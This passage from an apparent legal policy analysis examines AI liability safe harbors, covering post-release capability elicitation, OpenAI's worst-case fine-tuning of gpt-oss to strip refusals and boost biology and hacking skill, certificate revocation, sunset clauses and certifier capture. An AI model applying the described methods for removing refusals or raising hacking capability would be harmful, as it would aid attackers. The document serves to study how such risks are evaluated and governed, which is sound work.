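The same experiment included Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in this way. GPT-6 Astra's edits raised its score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. So small a gain would be expected if the model had little mathematical ability to bring out, but it doesn't prove this. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to do the task, but when they fail, a better method might still succeed.

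Some techniques in the earlier table fit one category better than the other. When a system finds the right answer by picking the best of a model's 100 attempts, the model already had the ability to produce that answer. When a small model learns from a larger one's explanations, at least some of what it gains comes from the larger model. A web browser is harder to classify because the information comes from the internet, but the skill of finding and using it belongs partly to the model.

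The distinction affects who should pay for the warehouse owner's $3 million of spoiled food. Suppose the method that researchers published in July amounted to letting the model keep its notes between steps, as ordinary products already did in March. Then the ability was unelicited, and the developer could have found it by testing the model as people normally use such models. A jury could call the March tests careless, but the developer would still win under a harbor that requires only "a test for hacking ability". The best legal answer is a stricter condition at release, such as requiring testers to use at least the tools and settings available to ordinary users.

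Now suppose the model had the ability in March but nobody knew how to bring it out. No test could have revealed it. The developer would probably win a negligence case, since it took all the care that existing knowledge allowed, so the harbor takes little from the owner that negligence law would have provided. The objection about later capabilities is therefore narrower than critics of harbors suggest, at least when they compare a harbor with negligence. Compared with strict liability, the harbor still makes the owner lose the full $3 million.

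The owner's one remaining argument is that a developer may be unable to foresee a particular method and still know that people will find better ones, because they have done so repeatedly. The review by Davidson and colleagues would be useful evidence for this. A jury might conclude that a careful developer would have allowed for some improvement before an irreversible release. A harbor that depends only on the score on release day would remove that argument.

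If the ability was absent in March, and the attacker's associates created it by training the model on a large private collection of material, most people would blame the associates first. The developer supplied something necessary, but so did whoever sold the associates their computers. The legal question is then how far a developer's responsibility extends to other people's changes. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability proposal, for example, the answer depends on whether the alteration was substantial and unforeseeable. A test at release can help answer that question if it shows how much work the alteration would take.

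Cost might be the most practical way to decide whether an ability was part of what the developer released. If a stranger can raise a model's score from 4 to 30 percent for $200, a court could reasonably decide that it was. If the same increase takes $5 million of data and computing, the stranger has done something closer to building a new model. No cutoff between these figures is obviously right, but experts could give evidence about cost, whereas they might never agree on whether an ability was really in the weights.

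### Testing a deliberately worsened version

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that the Trump administration's voluntary review program apparently excluded open models, and argued that it should cover them. Opponents of safety reviews for these models sometimes argue that testing is pointless because criminals will use a modified version. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, and that the possibility of removal is a poor reason not to install safeguards. This is a fair reply, but a certifier would still not know what the modified version can do.

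A developer can better judge what an open model could later do by modifying the model and testing the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of changes that a malicious user could feasibly make. Many earlier releases mainly reported how often the published model refused dangerous requests, which gave users some information about the model they were downloading but very little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

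*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. Staff tried to make the larger of the two models as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training tools and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They produced one version that no longer refused requests and others with additional training in each field, and did not release any of them.

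For comparison, they used OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level, and three leading open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the human experts. Under a harbor based on the published model's score, the model would have counted as having no ability on those questions. The modified version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

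The modified model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was publicly available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

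The hacking results changed much less. Extra training seemed to improve scores slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model succeeded in the more realistic simulated networks without hints. The staff tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached "High" in either field.

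This is good evidence that a developer can test for more than refusals before an open release, and that doing so can greatly change the result. The evidence that gpt-oss was safe to release is weaker, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the danger level and wanted to publish the model. OpenAI did get help from SecureBio and feedback from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. By contrast, Özcan and colleagues note that Meta had released its most advanced open models earlier in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

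### What a worst-case test can bound

A worst-case test estimates what people with a stated budget could get a model to do on the tasks tested, using the methods known at the time. This estimate is much more useful to a court than the published version's score. If the warehouse developer had spent $1 million trying to adapt its own model for burglary and failed, the owner's expert would struggle to argue that another week of ordinary testing would have exposed the danger.

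The estimate can still be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and covered some skills poorly, and that they used simple surrounding software, though other researchers had got better results with more elaborate designs. They did not test the model alongside other models. They also found that many of its failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. Better surrounding software might later compensate for some of these weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, similarly, had seemed slow and confused at its puzzle games until it could remember its own reasoning.

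The budget matters for the same reason. Under the results-based condition suggested earlier for a harbor, an independent team would have two weeks and $50,000, at most a twentieth of the money OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend. That budget might be realistic for a lone criminal but not for a government. Ball also estimated that the price of AI capabilities generally falls tenfold in a year. If the same were true of this work, an effort that cost $1 million in March 2025 would cost $100,000 by March 2026, and a test done at the original budget would no longer show what only wealthy attackers can do.

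The number of attempts can change the result as well. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional hacking problems. They suggest that a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. A pass mark of 5 percent therefore means little unless the statute also sets the number of tries.

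Comparisons with other models become outdated too. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little depended partly on which models were already public in the summer of 2025. Suppose ten developers each release an open model that scores 2 points higher on a hacking test than the last. Each can say it hardly advanced the frontier, but together they raised the top score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A harbor that protected any developer whose model was only slightly more dangerous than existing ones would protect all ten.

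A harbor conditioned on test results would also give the developer a reason not to try very hard during the test, since it gets protection when its attempt to make the model dangerous fails. OpenAI already had some incentive of this kind because it wanted to release gpt-oss, but no legal protection depended on the outcome. One partial check would be to give the testers a second model with a hidden ability that the certifier knows about. If they can't find it, their failure to find anything in the developer's model is weak evidence that nothing is there.

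No worst-case test can include a method that nobody has invented yet, so a legislature can only leave room for one. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying precautions at a level of ability somewhat below the one considered dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled when its setup improved. If a hacking score rose by the same factor, a model that just met a 5 percent limit would reach about 14 percent and stay below the dangerous level, but one that just met a 10 percent limit would reach about 29 percent and exceed it.

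Real scores won't multiply so neatly, and a score of zero is particularly uninformative. gpt-oss and o3 both failed completely in the simulated networks without hints, so the result doesn't show how close either was to succeeding. Giving hints or credit for partial progress can show earlier how close a model is. But a large buffer denies protection to models that would never have become dangerous, and some developers will then keep useful models closed. The buffer has to cover a longer period for an open model than for one a company runs itself, because that company can respond to new methods after release and so can accept a smaller buffer.

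Anyone who has the weights can also repeat the test later, because the original files don't change. In the warehouse example, a team that reran the March tasks in July with the newly published method would have learned, four months before the break-in, what the model could do. The Illinois bill would not have required anyone to rerun them, because its duty to follow a safety protocol ends at release.

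## Sunset clauses and revocation as ways to keep protection conditional

Rerunning a test after release affects a developer's liability only if the developer can lose its protection. A sunset clause ends the protection on a set date unless someone renews it. Revocation ends it earlier, in response to an event or new information.

A sunset clause or revocation can apply to the harbor statute, a certifier's license or one model's protection. If the statute expires, all developers lose the harbor, at least for future releases. If a certifier loses its license, its careful clients may lose protection along with the careless ones. Withdrawing one model's certificate affects only the people who rely on that certificate.

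### What SB 813 would have let expire

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), as it stood in March 2025, had no expiry date for the legal defense itself. It did have one for certifiers. The attorney general would designate them for three years, after which they had to apply again. The attorney general could also revoke a designation early on any of five grounds:

- The certifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
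- The certifier systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

The obsolescence ground matters most for capabilities that appear after release, because it would let the attorney general act before anyone got hurt.

The certifier's plan would set how long a model's certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. It would also have to explain how developers would report newly detected risks and incidents, and what would happen to developers that fell out of compliance. The certifier would have to decertify any model that did not meet its requirements. The defense would apply only if the model was certified at the time of the plaintiff's injury.

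The strength of the duty to decertify would depend on the certifier's own requirements. If a model only had to pass a hacking test once, before release, a hacking risk discovered eight months later would not violate them. But the same discovery could oblige the certifier to decertify a model that had to stay below a stated level of risk.

The bill also left unclear what happened to existing certificates when a certifier lost its designation. It defined a certifier as a body the attorney general had designated, so a court might have held that the certificates lapsed at once. But the court might equally have held that they lasted until someone withdrew them.

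Under Ball's proposal, if the government revokes a certifier's license, every company that certifier covers loses its protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's model then causes a disaster. A could lose its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid a certifier they know to be lax. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the government to use it only for serious misconduct. But the government may tolerate a lot of laxity before revoking a license if doing so would expose nine well-behaved companies to liability along with one bad one. Revocation would also be harder on open-weight developers. A company that hosts its own model can move to another certifier and change the model to meet the new standards, but the developer of a published model can only ask the new certifier to accept the existing copies as they are.

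### Who would notice, and how quickly

The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that the bill did not specify how the attorney general should monitor certifiers, beyond receiving each certifier's self-audit and annual report. Several groups doubted that the office had the money or technical knowledge to do this. The California Senate Appropriations Committee described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as unknown and potentially significant. The bill's author agreed to let the attorney general charge fees, which would help with funding but wouldn't by themselves supply the expertise.

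A coalition of three advocacy groups objected to the qualifying words in the grounds for revocation. A misleading plan justified revocation only if it was materially misleading, and repeated harm only if it was significant. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill for other reasons, also complained that "significant harm" had no objective definition. If a ground is vague, a certifier cannot tell what would lead to revocation, and the attorney general cannot be sure a revocation would survive a challenge.

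The coalition also worried that developers would keep their defense while the attorney general was still taking steps against the certifier, and even after the certifier had begun to decertify them. Some delay is likely under any procedure that removes protection only at the end, because an honest and competent investigation takes time.

The version that became law on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no harbor. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to write procedures for suspending or terminating a certifier's designation. The agency must consider factors including failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Suspension would be a useful addition to a harbor because the government could remove protection temporarily while it investigated. But under the California law, an audit is only evidence in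 a lawsuit, so ending a certifier's designation doesn't deprive anyone of a defense.

### One model over fourteen months

To see how much the timing rules matter, suppose a certifier approves an open-weight model and its developer publishes the weights in month 0. In month 8, researchers show that the model can break into industrial control systems. The certifier withdraws the certificate in month 10. In month 14, an attacker uses a copy of the model to shut down a warehouse's refrigeration, and $3 million of food spoils.

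The table shows the developer's position for that injury and for three earlier ones. "Exposed" means the victim can sue under ordinary law, with no guarantee of winning.

| Rule | Injury in month 5 | Injury in month 9 | Injury in month 11 | Injury in month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-date test | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Injury-date test | Protected | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
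| Revocation backdated to month 8 | Protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Revocation backdated to month 0 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Injury-date test with a 12-month expiry, if nobody revokes the certificate | Protected | Protected | Protected | Exposed |

Under the release-date test, withdrawing the certificate would not help the warehouse owner, or even someone injured ten years later. Under an injury-date test, the owner can sue, but a person injured in month 9 cannot, even though the danger was already public. Those two months could be especially dangerous, because attackers can read the researchers' work as soon as the certifier can.

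Backdating the revocation to month 8 closes that gap. Backdating it to the release would also expose the developer to the claim from month 5, when nobody knew about the problem. That is hard to justify if the developer tested honestly and met every condition. Full backdating makes more sense if the developer got its certificate by hiding a bad result, and a legislature could limit it to such cases.

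A 12-month expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If the certifier ignored the demonstration, the certificate would still lapse before the attack, unless the developer applied for renewal and the certifier granted it. A competent certifier would then test the model with the methods available in month 12, including the researchers' method from month 8. But a harmless model's certificate would expire too, so a university group would have to keep paying for new tests as long as people used its old model, or accept the risk of liability. An expiry combined with a release-date test would affect only later releases, since the developer would stay protected for everything it published during the first year.

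Even without the harbor's protection, a developer may win the lawsuit. Under negligence law, the warehouse owner has a weak claim if no test known in month 0 could have found the hacking ability, unless the developer responded badly after month 8. Losing the certificate therefore matters most when the certifier approved poor tests or when the law imposes strict liability.

### Liability comes back, but the copies stay out

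Withdrawing a certificate restores the victim's right to sue, but it doesn't give the developer back control over an open-weight model. For these models, revocation therefore has to prevent harm mainly through the threat of losing protection, which gives the developer a reason to take more care beforehand.

In the earlier worked example, a developer with permanent protection had no reason to spend $1 million on the unlisted safeguard, which would prevent $3 million of expected harm. Suppose instead that the developer expects half of any harm to happen after its protection ends. The safeguard would then save it $1.5 million times liability strength (L), so buying it makes sense if L is above two thirds. In that range, the risk of disaster falls from 0.8 percent back to 0.5 percent, the same as without a harbor.

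Below two thirds, the developer still skips the safeguard. The threat of revocation also makes the harbor less attractive, so the developer joins only if L is above about 0.17, rather than 0.1 under permanent protection. L is probably low when strangers misuse open-weight models, and there revocation may keep developers out of the harbor without making them more careful. A startup that doesn't expect to last until month 14 has even less reason to worry about losing protection then.

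After the demonstration in month 8, the developer can still warn the public and the most likely targets. It can notify the websites that distribute copies and the cloud companies that run the model for customers, so they can remove it or watch for misuse. Private copies would remain, but new ones would be harder to find. The developer can also publish defenses, such as the signs of an attack by the model or fixes for the flaws it exploits. This may be the most valuable step against hacking, because a repaired control system resists that attack however many copies of the model exist. Most biological dangers have no comparably quick fix. A detailed public warning can also help attackers, so the developer may need to tell the makers of the control systems privately first.

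Revocation can discourage these steps if the law handles it badly. Suppose the developer itself discovers the hacking ability in month 8. It loses its protection in month 10 if it tells the certifier, but keeps the certificate if it stays quiet and nobody else finds out. The RISE Act deals with part of this problem by requiring developers to update their documents within 30 days of discovering a material failure. A harbor could go further by backdating revocation for developers that conceal a discovery and giving better terms to those that report one.

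### Can a developer insure against losing its protection?

Developers can object that liability which may return at any time is hard to insure, and that a harbor on those terms does not provide the certainty that justified it. Ball makes a related argument about tort law in general, writing that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, along with day care providers and municipalities, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all. But his proposal includes revocation, so he evidently thinks developers could accept some risk of losing protection.

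The problem is worse for open weights. Suppose the developer buys a one-year insurance policy in month 0. The insurer hears about the demonstration in month 8, and in month 12 it excludes the model from the new policy or charges far more. By then the developer has also lost the certificate, so the harbor and affordable insurance disappear within about two months of each other. A company that hosts its model could fix it, show the insurer the new test results and ask for coverage again.

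The objection is strongest against backdating to the release, since the developer would have to pay for harm it had been legally protected against. It is weaker against an injury-date test. Without any harbor, the developer would have been exposed to liability from month 0, so even a ten-month certificate leaves it better off. But a university group might reasonably see very little value in ten months of certainty if its model will circulate for a decade.

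One compromise is a grace period that continues protection for, say, 60 days after a developer loses its certificate. In that time, a company that hosts its own model could repair it, and an open-weight developer could look for insurance and send out warnings. But the grace period wouldn't make already published copies of an open-weight model any safer, and victims injured during those 60 days would bear their own losses.

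Another compromise would let the developer keep its protection after a new discovery as long as it reported the danger promptly, notified hosts and helped with defenses. An insurer could price this more easily, because protection would depend on steps the developer can take and the insurer can check. The warehouse owner would still recover nothing if the developer took all these steps and the attack succeeded anyway. This arrangement makes most sense if the original tests were good, because prompt warnings in month 8 shouldn't excuse a decision to publish in month 0 after poor testing.

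A legislature could also reduce the protection in steps. Ball suggests a full harbor might apply only to harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption of due care above it. The protection could also step down over time, so that the developer has a full defense until the demonstration in month 8 and only the presumption afterward. A person injured in month 9 could then offer evidence that the developer had ignored the researchers, without waiting for the certifier to decide.

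### How renewal has worked for nuclear power and terrorism insurance

The usual argument for a sunset clause is that it makes legislators reconsider a protection once they know more. Congress has reconsidered two federal programs this way several times. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident and ensures that money is available for victims within those limits (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism coverage, and the government acts as a reinsurer by sharing very large losses. The terrorism program is not a liability harbor, but Congress designed it, like Price-Anderson, to protect an industry from losses the industry said it could not insure alone.

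| Program | Year of renewal | New expiry | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | 1975 | 1987 | Payments from reactor owners began to replace federal money |
| Price-Anderson | 1988 | 2002 | The most an owner could owe after an accident rose from $5 million to $63 million per reactor |
| Price-Anderson | 2005 | 2025 | Two agencies had to report to Congress before the next expiry |
| Price-Anderson | 2024 | 2065 | Federal coverage for accidents abroad quadrupled |
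| Terrorism insurance | 2005 | 2007 | The government's initial share of the risk fell |
| Terrorism insurance | 2007 | 2014 | The government would recover its payments from insurers faster, and domestic terrorism was added |
| Terrorism insurance | 2015 | 2020 | The government's share of losses above insurers' deductibles fell in stages from 85 to 80 percent |
| Terrorism insurance | 2019 | 2027 | Almost none |

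The early renewals of the Price-Anderson Act moved much of the cost of a nuclear accident from taxpayers to reactor owners. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress reviewed and modified the act at each extension. Congress also missed deadlines, and *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) lists lapses between 1987 and 1988 and between 2002 and 2006. In separate comments for the same group of contractors, Brown (2021) notes that congressional committees put two-year extensions of the Energy Department's authority into defense bills for 2003 and 2005. Reactors that already had coverage kept it during the gaps, because only the authority to cover new reactors expires.

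The latest nuclear renewal was much more routine. Congress had asked for reports by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change the act. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), dated January 2023, recommended continuing the act and expanding the department's own coverage of contractors. In March 2024 Congress put a 40-year extension in a package of six spending bills, according to *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop* (Picon, 2024). President Biden signed the package two days after its release, 21 months before the old authority was due to expire.

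Supporters had reason to want such a long term, since a reactor takes many years to build and pay off. A statement from the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito credited the act with providing the "necessary certainty" for nuclear power to expand. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* objected that the industry would be liable for only the first $16.1 billion of damage, when the Fukushima disaster had already cost more than $90 billion. For four decades, no expiry date will require Congress to reconsider that limit.

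Congress meant the terrorism insurance program to last three years. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, points out that the original law called the program "temporary" twice. The program has now lasted more than two decades past its original expiry, and private insurers have had little apparent success in developing a long-term replacement. Successive renewals made insurers carry more of the risk, for example by raising an insurer's deductible from 7 to 20 percent of its premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. But Congress has never changed the $100 billion limit on the losses the program covers, which would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation.

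When Congress missed the deadline at the end of 2014, the program lapsed for 12 days. Insurers had already filed exclusions with state regulators in case this happened. According to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Mike Crapo), these exclusions took effect automatically, and policyholders lost their terrorism coverage without notice. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an insurance lobbyist who said in June that companies were already writing policies to allow for a lapse at the next deadline, the end of 2027. The lobbyist wanted a quick renewal, but the 2014 exclusions show that insurers do prepare for these dates. This supports the developers' objection that it is hard to build insurance around a protection with an uncertain future.

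The 2026 renewal has gone smoothly so far. The House voted 373 to 15 in June for an extension to 2034, which Congressman Mike Flood's office called "must-pass" in *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). The Senate passed its own version in September without a recorded vote, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). Starting in 2029, the House bill would double the minimum loss required for an event to officially count as an act of terrorism, to $10 million, while the Senate bill would change only the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by October 9.

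Expiry dates led to substantial revisions of both programs, mostly to who would pay and how much. They never ended either program permanently, and the most recent completed renewals changed little. The terrorism program has never paid a claim, so Congress has seen little of how it works in practice that might force it to reconsider the program. An AI harbor would probably produce evidence much sooner, because people keep finding new things that published models can do. But developers would lobby for renewal, while most of the people who would benefit from a lapse wouldn't yet know that a model would injure them.

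Price-Anderson's expiry affects only new nuclear reactors. If a harbor's expiry likewise affected only new releases, every open-weight model published before the deadline would stay protected for as long as copies existed. Developers would also have a reason to rush to publish before the deadline. To avoid this, a legislature would have to apply the expiry to all injuries that occur after the deadline, including those caused by models already in circulation.

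The terrorism program's 2015 renewal is a better model in one respect, because Congress used it to make the Treasury collect data on the insurance market. Until then, the data had come mostly from private surveys. An AI harbor could require data collection from the beginning, so that legislators would know at the first renewal how many certified models had failed a later test, how long certifiers took to withdraw their certificates, and how many injured people had lost a lawsuit because of the harbor.

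## Who writes and checks the conditions: industry capture and audits

Sunset clauses and revocation work best when somebody notices that a model has become dangerous or a certifier has become lax. An audited condition gives that job to an independent body, which must check the condition before it counts as met. Critics reply that the industry will come to control that body or the rules it applies. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use the word "capture" only when an industry's deliberate efforts repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A weak rule doesn't prove capture by that definition, because legislators also write weak rules when they are hurried or poorly informed.

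A developer that wanted a harbor with easy conditions could try to influence the standard, the certifier or the public body that oversees both. In the warehouse example, developers might sit on the committee that writes the hacking test and persuade it that fifty multiple-choice questions are enough. If the committee still wrote a demanding test, the developer could hire a certifier known for lenient grading. If the attorney general was responsible for catching lenient certifiers, the industry could lobby to keep that office short of staff or legal powers. Any of these could prevent the warehouse owner from recovering the $3 million, because the developer would hold a valid certificate.

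### California's certifiers

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 was open to all three kinds of influence. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff described it that April, each certifier would write its own plan for deciding whether a model was safe enough, and the attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not modify it. The attorney general also had to consider whether the certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no minimum level of independence and listed no factors for judging it. Each year the certifier would audit its own board, funding and inclusion of civil society and report the findings to the attorney general. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to lower their standards.

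The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier itself. (In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing and promoting it to legislators.) Fathom told the staff that only a handful of organizations, including itself, probably had the expertise to qualify. The coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the bill doubted that anyone except Fathom could meet the requirements. The coalition also read the bill as requiring the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant deserved it. An attorney general with only one plausible applicant could hardly have demanded a stricter plan, or later revoked the designation without ending the scheme.

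Fathom's role was a conflict of interest, but it is weak evidence that AI developers had captured the bill. Fathom doesn't build models and says it takes no corporate donations. A would-be certifier profits when developers want its certificates, so it has a reason to favor a valuable legal shield and a standard that developers will tolerate. But it also needs legislators and courts to keep trusting those certificates.

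The industry's main trade groups opposed the bill, partly because they thought it excluded them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "the exclusion of industry participation" in the certifiers. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and worried that academic certifiers would overlook how companies test and fix their products in practice. These objections are evidence against the idea that developers wrote the bill for themselves, but little evidence of what would have happened five years later, when the certifiers would have depended on developers for their income.

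### How the legal protection disappeared

Over the next seventeen months, the legislature changed both what a certificate or audit would have done for a developer in court and who would have decided what counted as safe. The table shows these changes.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | Who would set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Each certifier, in a plan the attorney general could only accept or reject |
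| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care | Each certifier, above a baseline set by the attorney general |
| January 2026 | None | Each certifier, in a plan submitted to a new state commission |
| June 2026 | None | The commission |
| Amendments agreed in July 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | The commission |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The same | Nobody in particular; a state agency identifies existing standards and sets criteria for certifiers |

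The April 2025 amendments would also have required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules covering certifiers' boards, donors and income from certification. The presumption was gone by the January 2026 version and never returned, according to the texts kept by CalMatters, a news organization.

The groups that had fought the shield then dropped their opposition. In 2025 the bill's opponents included the state's plaintiffs' lawyers and several consumer and children's groups. By July 2026 only business and technology associations remained on the list of opponents in the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

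Those associations objected to the public commission that the June text would have created. Two of its seven seats would have gone to businesses that build or use AI, and the others to an academic, civil society, labor, the accountancy board and the attorney general. The Chamber argued that no seven people could have the expertise to write standards for every use of AI. On August 24 the legislature removed the commission and the state's duty to write safety standards from the bill. A day later the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed those changes in a letter that still opposed the bill.

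The letter also complained that the bill set few objective qualifications for certifiers. An applicant would need no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of its methods. This is a fair criticism, though deleting the standards that an auditor would have applied makes it harder to define a competent auditor. The Alliance proposes using international standards and accreditation, which would give companies one set of rules but leave California voters with little say over them.

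The legislature passed the bill on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, requires working groups on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives developers a formal role they lacked in 2025. Their engineers probably know more than anyone about how models fail, and a standard written without them might be unworkable. The danger of industry capture is also limited because an audit is only evidence. If the working groups endorse a weak hacking test, the warehouse owner's expert can tell the jury so, whereas under the March 2025 text the owner would already have lost.

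Critics of liability harbors predict that the conditions will weaken while the protection stays. A California bill lost its liability protection first, and the legislature weakened the state's role in setting standards afterward. This is a counterexample, but the bill was still in the legislature, where organized opponents were watching it. A shield already in force might be harder to remove because developers would have planned around it.

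### Ohio still offers the trade

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has a similar system of private certifiers but keeps the legal reward. If a model verified by a licensed certifier injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. The presumption would apply only if the verification was in force at the time and the harm came from a risk that the certifier was licensed to verify and had verified. A certificate about biological weapons would therefore not give the developer in the warehouse case this presumption. This limit improves on California's 2025 text.

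The presumption would be very hard to overcome. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had committed one of a few listed kinds of misconduct, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. The list covers intentional, willful or reckless misconduct, misleading the certifier, breaking promises made to it, failing a condition of the verification, hiding newly found risks, and ignoring corrections the certifier ordered. It does not include ordinary carelessness, so if the certifier had accepted the developer's shallow hacking tests, the warehouse owner could not win by proving that they were shallow.

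In practice this is much closer to an affirmative defense than to the milder presumption California considered. Because it is a presumption against liability, not just a presumption of due care, it would apparently also cover strict liability claims. The bill doesn't limit the protection to developers, so a company that used a verified model carelessly could claim it too.

Because so much depends on the certificate, the certifier's independence matters more in Ohio than in California. Ohio's bill has some good safeguards. The attorney general could license a certifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and the plan would have to include measurable outcomes. Certifiers would have to keep monitoring models after verifying them. Members of an advisory council, which might take over the licensing, could not work for AI companies or own shares in them except through funds. They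 would also have to wait a year after leaving the council before working for a developer or a certifier.

Other provisions would help an industry that wanted to loosen the rules. A certifier would propose its own definition of acceptable risk. It could change its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. If a certifier made its hacking test easier in January and the attorney general objected in June, the certifier would then have 30 days to revise its plan and decide which models needed reassessment. A model verified in February could keep its protection throughout. The council must have a member representing civil society, but the bill's definition includes business advocacy organizations, so a trade association could fill the seat. The bill also doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying their certifiers.

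Fathom, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, testified for the bill in March 2026. The hearing records in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) list no opponents at the first three hearings, so the committee had apparently not heard in person from plaintiffs' lawyers like those who fought California's version. The bill was still in a House committee in May. It will lapse when the two-year session ends on December 31 unless both chambers pass it.

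### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay the people who check them comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

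In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment in which they changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched that team's.

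Under the old arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while independent measurements found 59 percent. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors inspected plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their client. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain that result, so the changes worked mainly by altering the auditors' incentives.

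Pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. This result matters more for a harbor, because victims gain little from an honest report unless it changes what the developer does. The plants had a reason to respond because the board could fine them or shut them down, and the equivalent penalty for a developer would be losing its legal protection.

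The trial has two limits as a guide to AI. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the pooled fee or the repeat checks. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's hacking ability. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same smokestack, but they may get very different results from the same model if they use different tools or one team tries for longer.

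### Rating agencies and competition for clients

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, since the company that issues a bond usually picks the agency and pays for the rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its 2011 report that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them. Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies also assumed in their models that house prices would not fall nationwide, and many investors who paid nobody for ratings made the same mistake.

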